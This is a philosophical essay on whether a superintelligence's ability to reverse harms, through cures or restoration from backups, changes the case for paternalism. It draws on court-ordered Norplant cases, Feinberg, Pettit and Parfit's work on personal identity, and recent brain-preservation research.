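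### Offering finality and imposing it

Two-thirds of the students in the third study wanted to be able to exchange the poster. Refusing them for the sake of their own satisfaction would be paternalistic, even if much stronger evidence showed that people are happier with choices they cannot reverse. A soft paternalist might say that the students chose badly because they did not know about the research, but then the obvious remedy would be to tell them about it and ask again.

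People who want their own deaths to be final do not need restoration to be banned for everyone, just as people who sail across the Atlantic do not need aeroplanes to be banned. A person could instead ask for a guarantee of finality, a binding promise from whoever could restore her that they will not do so. It would still have to be worked out how anyone would grant such a guarantee and whether she could later withdraw it. If these problems can be solved, a climber can have a climb on which her life depends, and her brother can keep his backup.

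Leaving finality to individuals has two difficulties. The first is that an option can burden even people who decline it. At present, nobody has to explain why they are mortal. If revival were freely available, the climber's children might ask why she had refused it, and she would have to tell them that the climb was worth more to her with the risk of never coming back. She might accept a backup just to avoid that conversation. She may really have wanted a world in which the question never came up, and no private guarantee can give her that.

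The other difficulty is competition. In a race down a dangerous mountain, skiers with backups could take risks that would be reckless for anyone else. The others would have to accept backups, ski more slowly or take a much greater risk of losing everything. Organisers could hold separate races, as they do for other advantages, but the same pressure might arise in soldiering or rescue work, where it would be harder to separate the two groups.

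These losses are real and might reasonably lead some people to regret the arrival of restoration, but they do not justify denying it to everyone. Most people who die have not made a choice that permanence could make more meaningful. A girl who drowns when a ferry sinks, for example, chose only to board the ferry. If a superintelligence could revive her and she would want it to, leaving her dead so that climbers could feel their own choices were serious would put the whole burden on her for the sake of something only they value.

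## The case that reversibility also makes intervention easier to justify

If a superintelligence could restore a woman's fertility in an afternoon, a surgeon would have less reason to refuse her request to be sterilised. A judge who wanted to stop her having children would also have less reason to hesitate before ordering the operation against her will. If a harmful choice matters less because someone can undo it, then overriding a person's choice also matters less when someone can undo the override.

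A superintelligence could pause a man for a day, postpone what he was about to do, or heal an injury he wanted to keep, then undo the effects if he still objected. This ability would not much change the case for overnight detention, which is already fairly easy to make up for. It would matter more for drastic measures, such as sterilisation, that people now rule out partly because they are permanent.

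### Holding someone for a short time

Mill's example of the unsafe bridge is a poor precedent for this argument. *On Liberty* justifies seizing the traveller because he does not want to fall, not because he is held only briefly. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks only the traveller can judge whether crossing is worth the danger, so others may warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. Mill forbids holding him back at the risky bridge even though a minute's delay would be just as easy to make up for there.

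Feinberg allows more, because he thinks a brief detention can be justified even if the choice turns out to have been voluntary. Suppose a policeman sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an axe. Hardly anyone in his right mind would choose this, so the policeman may stop him by force. A tribunal could then decide whether the choice was really his. It would not make Doe prove that he was sane or consider whether losing the hand was wise.

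This permission to detain people depends partly on the harm being permanent. Feinberg thinks people kill themselves for such varied reasons that nobody can presume a suicidal choice is involuntary. Holding a suicidal man while others question him is justified because the risk is great and death is irrevocable. If a superintelligence could reliably revive him, detaining him might be a smaller loss to him, but there would also be less reason to do it.

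### Court-ordered contraception

In December 1990 the Food and Drug Administration approved Norplant, which gave American judges a new, reversible way to intervene. A doctor inserts six matchstick-sized capsules under the skin of a woman's upper arm, and they release a contraceptive hormone for up to five years. Taylor (1992), in *Court-Ordered Contraception*, reports that Norplant was almost as effective as sterilisation in its first year. But a doctor could remove it in a short procedure, and 86 per cent of women who then tried to conceive were pregnant within a year.

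On 2 January 1991 Judge Howard Broadman of Tulare County, California, sentenced Darlene Johnson, who had pleaded guilty to child abuse after beating two of her children with a belt and an extension cord. According to Taylor, Broadman offered her four years in jail, or one year in jail and three on probation with Norplant. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge to Let Birth Control Order Stand* (1991) reports that Johnson asked whether the device would harm her, and agreed after the judge replied that it was reversible and that government regulators had approved it. Her lawyer was not there. He later pointed out that nobody had used the word "surgery", but Broadman ruled that her consent was knowing and voluntary.

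Permanent sterilisation would have been much harder to defend. In 1942 the Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising repeat offenders because it treated similar crimes unequally, sparing embezzlers but not chicken thieves. Justice Douglas also described having children as a basic right. An implant seemed to avoid the problem because Johnson could have children again when her probation ended.

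In *Guarding Against Coercion While Ensuring Access*, Gold counts thirteen states where legislators proposed paying women on welfare to use Norplant between 1991 and 1994, and seven where they proposed requiring it for some women. A Texas proposal offered $300 for accepting the implant and $200 more for keeping it five years. None of the bills passed, but judges in at least five states made the implant a condition of a sentence. In Illinois, Lisa Ann Smith, who had also pleaded guilty to child abuse, needed the court's approval to have the implant removed.

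Critics saw that a woman could not reverse the implant by herself. The ACLU's *What Is Norplant?* notes that it works automatically, that officials can easily check it, and that only a medical professional can remove it, all of which make it a better instrument of control than the pill. Even women who had chosen it freely could have trouble getting it removed. Arnow (1996), in *The implantation of rights*, found that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for insertion in all fifty states, but that three of them covered early removal only if it was medically necessary. In those states, a woman who did not meet that condition and could not afford the procedure had no way to reverse the contraceptive early unless the state changed its policy.

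Critics also doubted that women like Johnson had really consented. *Hidden in plain sight*, a review of research on coercion and long-acting contraceptives, calls consent "illusory" when the alternative is prison. It adds that women who accepted an implant to get out of prison often had no access to anyone who could remove it.

The courts never decided whether Broadman's order was lawful. Johnson tested positive for cocaine and went to prison, and an appeal court dismissed her case as moot in April 1992. But Broadman had also forbidden a woman convicted of possessing heroin to become pregnant during her five years of probation, and the California Court of Appeal struck down that condition in *People v. Zaring* (1992). The court assumed for the sake of argument that a judge might try to protect a child not yet conceived, but held that he could use less drastic means. It also criticised Broadman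 for apparently imposing his own social values.

The court followed *People v. Pointer* (1984), in which another California court had rejected a similar ban on a mother whose strict macrobiotic diet had seriously harmed her children. That court suggested regular pregnancy tests instead, with supervised medical care during any pregnancy and, if necessary, foster care for the baby. It also worried that a woman facing prison might feel forced to have a secret abortion. Both bans would have ended with probation, but neither court thought this was enough to justify them. A restriction on an important right can be unnecessary even if it is temporary.

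These cases are imperfect evidence for the symmetry argument. Broadman wanted to protect children, so his orders were not paternalistic. Reversibility was only one of Norplant's attractions, and *Pointer* shows that judges had tried to ban pregnancy before Norplant existed. Officials also don't always insist on reversible methods. In 2017 a Tennessee judge offered inmates 30 days off their sentences for accepting an implant or a vasectomy. According to the ABA Journal's *Judge offers shorter sentences for offenders who get vasectomies or contraceptive implants*, 32 women received implants and 38 men signed up for vasectomies. The ABA Journal's *Suit claims reduced-sentence offer for birth control and sterilization* reported that one woman who later wanted her implant removed learned that it would cost her $250.

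Still, reversibility helped Broadman reassure Johnson, and it let legislators propose something that sounded milder than sterilisation. Illinois responded in 1993 by forbidding judges to require contraception as part of a sentence. Tennessee passed a law against basing sentences on a defendant's willingness to be sterilised, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Sullivan v. Benningfield* (2019).

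### What an override costs even if someone undoes it

An override, like a harm, has still happened even after everything is put back, and it takes time. If a superintelligence pauses a woman for a day without her noticing, she has still missed the day, and perhaps her sister's wedding. Some choices are possible only on a particular date, so delaying them is the same as forbidding them. A woman of 41 who has to keep a contraceptive implant for three years may never be able to have a child, even if the implant does no damage.

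The same could be said of a self-inflicted harm that a superintelligence later repairs, but the two cases differ in whether the person consented. A man who knowingly takes a harmful drug has accepted the week of illness that follows. If others lock him up for a week to keep him from the drug, they do so without his consent. Feinberg relies on the legal maxim that nobody is wronged by what he consents to. So if the two weeks are equally unpleasant, there is an additional objection to locking him up.

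This still allows some overrides. The man at the bridge would thank the bystander, and Doe might thank the policeman. But the intervener needs a good reason besides the promise to undo the intervention. Reversibility can make that reason sufficient by reducing the harm the override does.

### How temporary overrides add up

Suppose a superintelligence makes everyone wait a day before doing anything dangerous. A woman who climbs every weekend would spend 52 days a year waiting for permission, and she would have to organise the rest of her life around the delays, even though each one seems trivial.

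Feinberg's limit on temporary detention partly prevents this. Once the climber has shown that she understands the danger and still wants to go, officials have no grounds for holding her longer, and they would find it hard to justify asking her the same thing the following Saturday. But an official can always find something new to ask about, such as a change in the weather, signs that she is tired, or a recent quarrel with her husband.

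*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. The history of Norplant partly bears this out. Broadman ordered it for a woman who had beaten her children, and within a few years legislators had proposed it for women who were merely poor. But doctors, lawyers and civil liberties groups objected, the bills failed, and the practice became less common later in the decade.

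Therefore, nobody can judge a temporary override entirely by itself. An intervener who considers only today's delay will think it matters little every time, just as a man who considers only today's overdose may think it matters little if he knows that someone will revive him. This is a reason to limit how long and how often anyone may delay a person, and to limit reopening a matter she has settled, but not a reason to let Doe use the axe.

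### A power that nobody has used yet

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has a more fundamental objection. He belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his definition: one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices the other is in a position to make. This is domination even if he never uses the power. A slave whose master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could start interfering tomorrow.

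Good intentions do not prevent domination. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) cites Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider still has the reins. Pettit also counts paternalism as a clear case of domination, since the paternalist acts on his own view of what is good for someone and discounts that person's view.

On this account, a superintelligence that could pause anyone at will would make everyone unfree, even if it always restored them or never paused anyone at all. Restoring people can make up for having paused them, but it leaves the superintelligence with the power to pause them, which is what Pettit objects to. A promise to leave some matters to human beings would not be enough either. *The Solved World*, an essay about life under a benevolent superintelligence, calls such protected areas "enclosures" because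 people would have them only by the superintelligence's permission.

Luck replies that people should not want to be completely free of domination. If humanity grew decadent and decided to attack every civilisation that might threaten its comforts, he argues, it would be better to have a superintelligence that could stop this than one that could never act against human wishes. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents cannot care for their children properly without dominating them to some extent. Luck therefore suggests that people should want as much freedom as they can have while still leaving someone able to interfere for the right reasons.

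Neither example gives much support to paternalism. The attack would harm others, and Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. He leaves open how much paternalism towards adults is right, so his argument does not show that saving a competent woman from her own choice is one of the right reasons.

But Pettit's objection doesn't settle whether to delay a particular choice. A superintelligence that let everyone take harmful drugs and cured them afterwards would have just as much power over them as one that made them wait a day, since it could withhold the cure. To reduce its domination, people would need some way to challenge its decisions and make it stop. Rost doubts that better institutions alone could provide this, because people who can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning can't tell when its interference is arbitrary. A one-day delay under a published rule is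 a more hopeful case, since anyone can see whether it has lasted too long, but someone would still need the power to make the superintelligence end it.

### A drug that can be cured

Feinberg imagines a Mr Roe who asks Dr Doe for a drug and is told it will harm him. In one version Roe insists the doctor is wrong. In another he says he wants to harm himself, and in a third that the pleasure will be worth it. A superintelligence that could cure the damage could let Roe take the drug and cure him later, or make him wait a day and then let him take it if he still wants to.

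A day's delay might help Roe if he has his facts wrong, since others could show him the evidence. If he wants to harm himself, they could use the day to look for signs of illness, though Feinberg insists that the strangeness of his choice does not by itself prove that he is ill. If he has weighed the pleasure against the damage, they will probably learn nothing from the delay, and he will get his drug a day late.

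The earlier formula can be extended to compare the two policies. Let m be the chance that Roe's choice is not voluntary enough, and let L, i and r be the permanent loss, the interim loss and the chance that the cure works, as before. Let q be the chance that a day's delay would expose the problem with his choice if there is one, and d the cost to him of waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

qm[(1 − r)L + ri] > d

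The left side is the harm that the delay is expected to prevent. It leaves out any harm that Roe has truly chosen, so a soft paternalist could accept it. The table uses invented numbers, with m = 0.3, L = 100 and d = 1.

| Chance that the cure works (r) | Interim loss (i) | Chance that the delay exposes a problem (q) | Expected harm prevented | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | Delay, then permit |
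| 0.99 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Permit, then cure |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.5 | 6.1 | Delay, then permit |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.6 | Permit, then cure |

With an interim loss of 5 and an even chance of exposing a problem, the delay is worthwhile until the cure works about 98 per cent of the time. In the memory-drug example, stopping the man altogether imposed a loss of 10 instead of 1, and was worthwhile only until the cure worked about 70 per cent of the time. The symmetry argument is partly right, because a temporary override that does little harm can remain justified after a better cure has removed the case for a lasting one.

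But when the cure is quick, painless and almost certain, even a day's delay is hard to defend. If Roe thinks the doctor is wrong, he might also learn more from one unpleasant evening than from a day of argument. The answer changes if the drug would make him suffer badly before the cure. It also changes if the drug is addictive and might leave him unwilling to be cured, because letting him take it might then only postpone overriding him.

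How much a person loses by waiting matters as much as how well the cure works. If Roe wants the drug for a party tonight, a day's delay means he won't have it there. A superintelligence might be able to find out in a minute's conversation whether he understood the risk. If it could, a day's delay would be unjustified. The California judges asked whether there was a less drastic way to protect the child, and the same test would apply here.

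## Whether restoration would give back the person who was lost

It is easy to tell whether a superintelligence has mended a broken jaw, but it may be unclear whether it has brought back a person who died. Suppose a man dies in a fall, and a superintelligence uses his backup to make someone with his face, memories and opinions. His wife is overjoyed, but this person may be her husband or only a very good copy of him. She can't find out by asking, because a copy would also say that he was her husband.

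Whether the restored person would be the same person is one of the doubts that r, the chance that restoration works, has to account for. If the man who wakes is someone else, the husband's death is as permanent as any death today. The same doubt limits what officials could do in the name of reversibility, because if they paused someone by destroying his body and restoring him from a backup the next day, they might have killed him.

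### Three ways back

Reviving a preserved body raises the fewest doubts about identity, because the same brain starts working again. Surgeons already do something similar for short periods in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, cooling a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patient later wakes with memory and personality largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, treats this as evidence that long-term memories depend on the brain's structure and can survive a pause in its activity. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. The main uncertainty is whether enough of the brain survives.

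A superintelligence might repair a brain gradually, replacing damaged cells one at a time with living cells or artificial parts while the patient stayed awake and talking. The body already replaces much of its own matter over the years, and nobody calls that death. It is less clear whether the same person would remain if the repairs eventually replaced every cell.

Recovery from a backup doesn't require any of the original brain. A superintelligence could give the recorded mind a newly grown body or run it on a computer, long after the original brain was destroyed.

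*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) mentions two technologies that might one day make a preserved brain function again. Molecular nanotechnology might repair the tissue itself, while whole brain emulation would reproduce the brain's inner workings in a computer model. People who pay for preservation can't be sure which of these they will get. Emulation would use the preserved brain only as a record, so someone who had hoped to wake in her own head would in effect be relying on a backup.

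If the restored mind runs on a computer, it may not be conscious. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think anything with the right organisation can be. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that tiny machines replace a man's neurons one by one with artificial parts that behave exactly like them, so his behaviour never changes. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have taken him from fully conscious to not conscious at all. If it faded, he might end up seeing only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that the man would stay fully conscious.

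The argument assumes that an artificial part can do everything a neuron does, as Chalmers acknowledges. Someone who thinks people can be badly wrong about their own experience may also find the fading less absurd. A superintelligence could avoid the problem by growing a biological brain, but a conscious man with the dead man's memories might still be someone else.

### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in the traveller's body and destroys the body. A machine on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter, and the replica remembers stepping into the scanner. In a second version, the scanner does not destroy the traveller's body but damages his heart. He has a few days to live, and he can speak to the replica who will take over his life.

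Dying with a backup is like using Parfit's teletransporter, except that the scan happens before death and the replica may take much longer to arrive. Chalmers applies Parfit's reasoning to backups and uploading, which Parfit did not discuss.

On a bodily view, a person survives only if the brain or the living body survives. The traveller therefore dies on Earth, and the man on Mars is a new person with false beliefs about his past. Someone who dies leaving a backup stays dead, however many times a superintelligence restores the backup. He could survive if the superintelligence instead revived his preserved body, because the brain would still be his.

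On a psychological view, a person survives through the right kind of continuity between earlier and later states of mind, including memories. Most people who hold this view would say the traveller reaches Mars and the dead man comes back from his backup, but they can disagree about whether copying provides the right kind of continuity. Perry (2000), who advocates preserving the dead, takes an especially generous view in *Forever for All*. He requires genuine recollections and a feeling that "I was there and I am now here", but he doesn't think the connection has to be continuous, so a replica made long after someone's death could count as that person's resurrection.

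Similarity alone would not make a restored person the one who was lost. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even though the twin had the same thoughts. Someone who thinks psychological continuity makes a person the same over time can reply that a backup, unlike the twin, has memories that came from the original person's life.

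That reply does not help when the original is still alive. Chalmers imagines that someone copies the mind of a man called Dave into a computer without harming his body. BioDave has the old body, and DigiDave runs on the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's body during the scan could have turned the copy into Dave.

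On the closest-continuer view, restoration could give back the person who was lost. Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave, the biological original, if he exists, and DigiDave, the upload, if he doesn't. This seems to make a man's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Suppose a climber falls into a crevasse and a superintelligence, believing that he is dead, restores him from his backup. The man in the clinic is the climber if the climber has died, but a copy if the climber is still alive, even though nothing about the man in the clinic differs between the two cases.

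Chalmers also gives an argument that restoration would bring back the original person. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with artificial parts that work in the same way. After 100 months none of the original brain remains, but it is hard to name a month in which Dave died. If he survives this, he should also survive if the surgeons take hours, or minutes. It is then hard to explain why he would die if they replaced everything at once, which would be much like restoring him from a perfect backup. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter because each one passes Dave's identity to the next. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

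Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which he cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person dies. Even among those who favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 22 per cent leaned towards thinking that the person dies.

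### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit thought that people who argue about whether the traveller reaches Mars are worrying about the wrong thing. He imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and transplanting each half into a different body. Both patients wake with his memories and character. They are different people, so they can't both be him, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet if the surgeons had transplanted only one half and the other had been lost, the man would have survived. Parfit concluded that having two successors instead of one can't be as bad as dying.

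The man is therefore not identical to either patient, but he has lost nothing that gave him reason to care about surviving. Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R, are what matter in survival, and a person can have this relation to two people at once. On this view, someone who dies with a recent backup keeps most of what matters, whether or not the person restored from it is the same person.

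Many people will feel that Parfit's view leaves something out. A dying woman who hopes to see her daughter's wedding wants to be there herself, and it may not comfort her that someone with her memories will be there. Parfit would answer that once we know this, there is no further fact about whether she will be there. If he is wrong, restoration may give the daughter nearly everything she wants while giving her mother nothing. The daughter's happiness could not then justify letting the mother take a fatal risk on the grounds that restoration would be good for the mother.

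The table shows what each view implies for different kinds of restoration. The last column shows whether, according to Parfit, the person keeps what matters, even if identity is lost or unclear.

| What happens | Bodily view | Psychological view | Closest-continuer view | What matters, for Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence revives a preserved body, memories intact | The person survives | The person survives | The person survives | Kept |
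| It replaces the brain bit by bit with artificial parts | Doubtful, because no living brain remains at the end | The person survives | The person survives | Kept |
| It restores a dead person from a backup | The person is dead | The person survives, if copying is the right kind of continuity | The person survives, if nobody continues them more closely | Mostly kept, if the backup is recent |
| It wakes a backup while the original is alive | The original survives and the other is a copy | Both have a claim, but they can't both be the person | The original survives and the other is a copy | Kept in both |

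### The missing month

Suppose a woman makes a backup of herself on 1 March. During the month she ends a ten-year quarrel with her sister, and on 31 March she dies in a car crash. The woman restored from the backup in April thinks it is still the beginning of March, and she is still angry with her sister, who remembers their reconciliation. They may or may not make peace again.

Suppose a woman's mind is backed up at the start of March, she dies in a car crash on 31 March, and she is restored from the backup in April. If she had survived the crash but lost her memory of March, her family would have said that she had amnesia, not that she had died. Someone who thinks personal identity depends on psychological continuity can say the same about the woman who wakes from the backup. But the woman driving on 31 March might disagree, because the woman who wakes in April won't remember anything she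 thought or did that month. If the person who lived through March is gone, the backup has saved only an earlier version of her.

Parfit considered a smaller case of this kind. Some sleeping pills leave people awake for a while but make them forget the last part of the evening. A man who has taken one may lie in bed thinking, knowing he won't remember those thoughts in the morning. The man who wakes will be psychologically continuous with him as he was earlier in the evening, but not as he is now. Few people would be terrified of such a pill, which suggests that a gap in continuity need not be as bad as death. But the man's brain survives the night, and a bodily theorist would say this is why he has nothing to fear.

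The length of the gap matters too. A woman of 55 whose only backup was made at 25 would wake not knowing her children. Parfit's psychological connectedness comes in degrees, so on his view she would keep far less of what matters than someone who lost a month. Her case might be closer to death than to amnesia, even if the restored woman was delighted to be alive.

The formula can include this loss in i, the interim loss, which should grow with the age of the backup. In the memory-drug example, with a 0.3 chance of a mistake, a permanent loss of 100 and a loss of 10 from overriding the choice, restoration that works 95 per cent of the time would justify permitting the choice only if i were below about 30. It might easily be that low for someone with a backup from that morning, but probably not if the backup were thirty years old.

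More frequent backups would shorten the gap but might not eliminate it. *Structural brain preservation* suggests that short-term memory probably depends on fragile activity that current methods are unlikely to preserve. Even someone whose brain was preserved at the moment of death might lose the last few minutes, but most people would consider that a small loss.

### What researchers have shown

Whichever of these views is right, a person cannot be restored if their body or backup has lost the necessary information. Nobody has revived a preserved human being or made a working backup of a human mind. Researchers have obtained more modest results, mostly with animals.

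German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) reported some of the most striking results in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. They soaked thin slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, in protective chemicals and cooled them to −196 °C, so that the liquid in them turned to glass without forming damaging ice. They kept the slices cold for between ten minutes and seven days. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another, and repeated stimulation could still strengthen the connections between them, which neuroscientists think is part of how brains learn.

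The researchers then cooled whole brains inside the skull and stored them for up to eight days before slicing. Only about one attempt in three gave them tissue they could test. The slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours in any case, so the researchers could observe only short-term recovery. They did not revive any mice or test whether the tissue still held a particular memory. German and colleagues warned that the method might not work for large organs and that the results had little bearing on cryonics, the preservation of dead people at low temperatures, because they had not studied the damage that occurs around death. German told Science Focus, in *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, that the study was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis".

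*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes some evidence about memory from an experiment in which roundworms learned a behaviour and still showed it after researchers vitrified and revived them. One of the paper's authors had carried out the experiment, and nobody has independently repeated it. These worms have about 300 neurons, whereas a human brain has roughly 86 billion.

*Honey, I shrunk the brain* (2026) discusses samples from a human brain preserved in more realistic conditions. The man's brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his legal death, and another three hours passed before preservation began. After four years in storage, the samples had shrunk severely but had no obvious ice damage. Researchers could still identify synapses, the connections between neurons, though this does not show that anyone could recover the memories those synapses helped to store.

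Nobody can yet test this directly, so Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. Thirty-three were specialists in the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the lists of a general neuroscience conference. They estimated the chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from an animal's brain preserved perfectly with chemical fixatives and cold. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so the median is a poor guide to what most of them thought.

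The neuroscientists gave a median chance of 40 per cent that someone could in theory use the structure of such a brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory. The median rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells. About 70 per cent agreed that memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but they disagreed on how much finer detail a record would need. Memory specialists were more doubtful about decoding than the others, with a median of 30 per cent against 50, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

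These numbers are informed guesses. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others replied, so the sample may over-represent people interested in the subject. Kendziorra is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preservation.

The same researchers later surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), which described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose synapses looked intact in brain samples. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that the brain kept enough of the patient's memory and personality for future revival to be possible. Overall, 47.0 per cent thought it implausible that preservation could lead to revival, and 27.9 per cent thought it plausible. Doctors know more about dying patients than about how brains store memories,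 so the neuroscientists' answers are probably better evidence on that point. Neither survey asked whether the person who woke would be the one who had died.

Building a mind from the record would be another problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes large advances since 2008, including complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains. Computers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons. No method can yet record every signal from nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once. To map the wiring in full detail, researchers have to remove the brain and cut it into extremely thin slices. They still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

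According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons in March 2026. The model made a simulated body walk and groom itself, but it could not form memories. A person restored with the same limitation would have the same injury that the memory drug could have caused.

In 2024, the neuroscientists' median estimate for the first human emulation was around 2125. A superintelligence might achieve one much sooner. It might also scan a living brain without harming it, repair tissue molecule by molecule and grow a new body. These powers are assumed, however, and research on mice, worms and flies has not shown that they are possible.

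Even a superintelligence would need enough information to restore someone. Chalmers suggests that it might reconstruct a person who had never made a backup from brain scans, genes, videos, writings and other people's memories, since knowing how human brains work would rule out many possibilities. But Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a woman's diary might copy her style and opinions, yet would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down. The diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. If two different childhoods could have led to the same diary, even a superintelligence could not tell from the diary which one she had.

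### Adding the doubt to the formula

Suppose a man wants to take a drug that will kill him if his choice is a mistake, and a superintelligence could restore him only from a backup made that morning. The figures are the same as in the memory-drug example, with an interim loss of 5. If restoration produces a healthy person with his memories 95 per cent of the time, and this person is certainly him, the expected loss is about 2.9, so others should let him take the drug.

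Now suppose they are only 60 per cent confident that coming back from a backup counts as survival. The effective value of r is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, and the expected loss becomes

0.3[(1 − 0.57) × 100 + 0.57 × 5] ≈ 13.8

This is more than the 10 assigned to overriding him, so they should override him. They should permit the choice only if they are at least 74 per cent confident that he would survive. Perfect technology would lower that threshold only to about 70 per cent, because better engineering can't resolve doubt about what a person is.

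The kind of restoration therefore matters as well as its reliability. If the superintelligence could repair the man's own brain gradually, others might be 95 per cent confident that he would survive. If the chance of technical success were still 95 per cent, the expected loss would be about 4.3, and they should let him go ahead.

Someone who agrees with Parfit would replace the 60 per cent with their confidence that restoration preserves what matters, which might be well above 60 per cent even if identity remained unclear. Parfit also thought that in some cases there is no answer to whether a later person is the same one. In those cases the 60 per cent would not be a probability, but it could represent the share of what matters that the man would keep. If he kept that share whenever restoration worked, the result would be roughly the same.

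A soft paternalist would first want to know what the man believes. If he has thought about the teletransporter and accepts the risk of being replaced by a copy, he understands his choice as well as anyone could, and others should respect it. If it has never occurred to him that he might not be the one who wakes, he may be unaware of the most important risk he is taking. A bystander should at least mention it to him, even if the backup is flawless.

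### A thousand losses or a million

The formula covers one person at a time, so it doesn't show the risk of losing many people together. Suppose a million people who have died await restoration, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost. If the failures are independent, almost certainly about 1,000 people will be lost. But if every backup depends on the same storage system, there may be a 99.9 per cent chance that everyone comes back and a 0.1 per cent chance that nobody does.

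The average is 1,000 losses in both cases, and each person's r is 0.999, so the formula would give a bystander deciding whether to stop one man the same answer in both. A government deciding whether a whole population may rely on backups has more reason to worry about the shared system, because that system could lose entire families and towns at once, leaving nobody who remembered them. Sunstein's separate principle for catastrophic harms would support extra precautions here. Engineers could store backups in several places and formats, and test some of them before anyone needed them.

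The risk that a restored person is not the original is also shared. If recovery from a backup is not survival, it is not survival for anyone. Even with perfect technology, a person who is 60 per cent confident that recovery is survival should think there is a 40 per cent chance that all of the million are dead and that a million new people have taken their places. She should not expect 600,000 to come back and 400,000 to be lost.

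Nobody would be able to tell whether restoration had brought back the person who was lost. The new people would remember the old lives and insist that they had survived. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading became common, most people would come to believe that their friends and relatives had survived it. People would probably come to believe the same about restoration from backups, whether or not it was true. Waiting would not help, because another million successful restorations would provide no better evidence than the first. Extra backups would not help either, since they would all raise the same doubt. Preserving people's bodies would reduce the risk, because a superintelligence might then be able to repair their original brains.

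## Who may order a restoration, and what if the person refuses it

Even if everyone agreed that a woman restored from a backup would be the same woman who had died, someone would still have to decide whether to restore her. If she had left instructions never to do so, her death would last for as long as people followed them, even though a superintelligence might be able to undo it.

### People who do not want to come back

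Helen, at ninety-five, might decide that her life is complete, stop the treatment that keeps her alive, and leave orders that nobody is to revive her. Her backup is intact, but restoring her would be an override, because it would undo her choice against her will. She could not object until it had already happened.

Martin is alive and healthy. He asks a superintelligence to alter his brain so that he will always be blissful and never want to change back. The superintelligence could return him to his old self in a minute, but he sincerely declines whenever anyone offers this.

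Feinberg describes a less fanciful case, in which a man wants to start taking an addictive drug. If the man wrongly believes that he can settle at a steady dose, his choice is not voluntary enough, because he doesn't know what he is risking. But suppose he knows that his craving will grow, can afford the drug, will never try to give it up, and expects a short life that is pleasant throughout. Feinberg suspects that even this man may know the facts without fully appreciating them, and suggests that he talk to people in the late stages of addiction. If he does and still wants the drug, Feinberg concludes that his choice is voluntary even by the strict standard for irrevocable harms.

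Feinberg treated the choice as practically irrevocable because addiction is so hard to escape. A painless cure would make escape easy, but this man would never ask for it, so his life would go just as Feinberg described. A bystander who had misjudged him, and later learned that he had never understood the risk, could correct the mistake only by having him cured against his will. So whether the harm can be undone depends on whether anyone is allowed to do that.

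### Who may give the order

The easiest cases are those where the dead person left no instructions. Almost everyone who drowns when a ferry sinks would want to come back, so whoever can restore them should presume this, just as a bystander presumes that a man on an unsafe bridge doesn't want to fall. A passenger who turns out not to want her life back can say so once she is restored.

A backup can be as good in ten years as it is today, so preserving it would keep the same options open while we wait, which is a reason to preserve it. But the passenger would miss those ten years, and her parents might not live to see her return. Those losses are a reason to restore her promptly.

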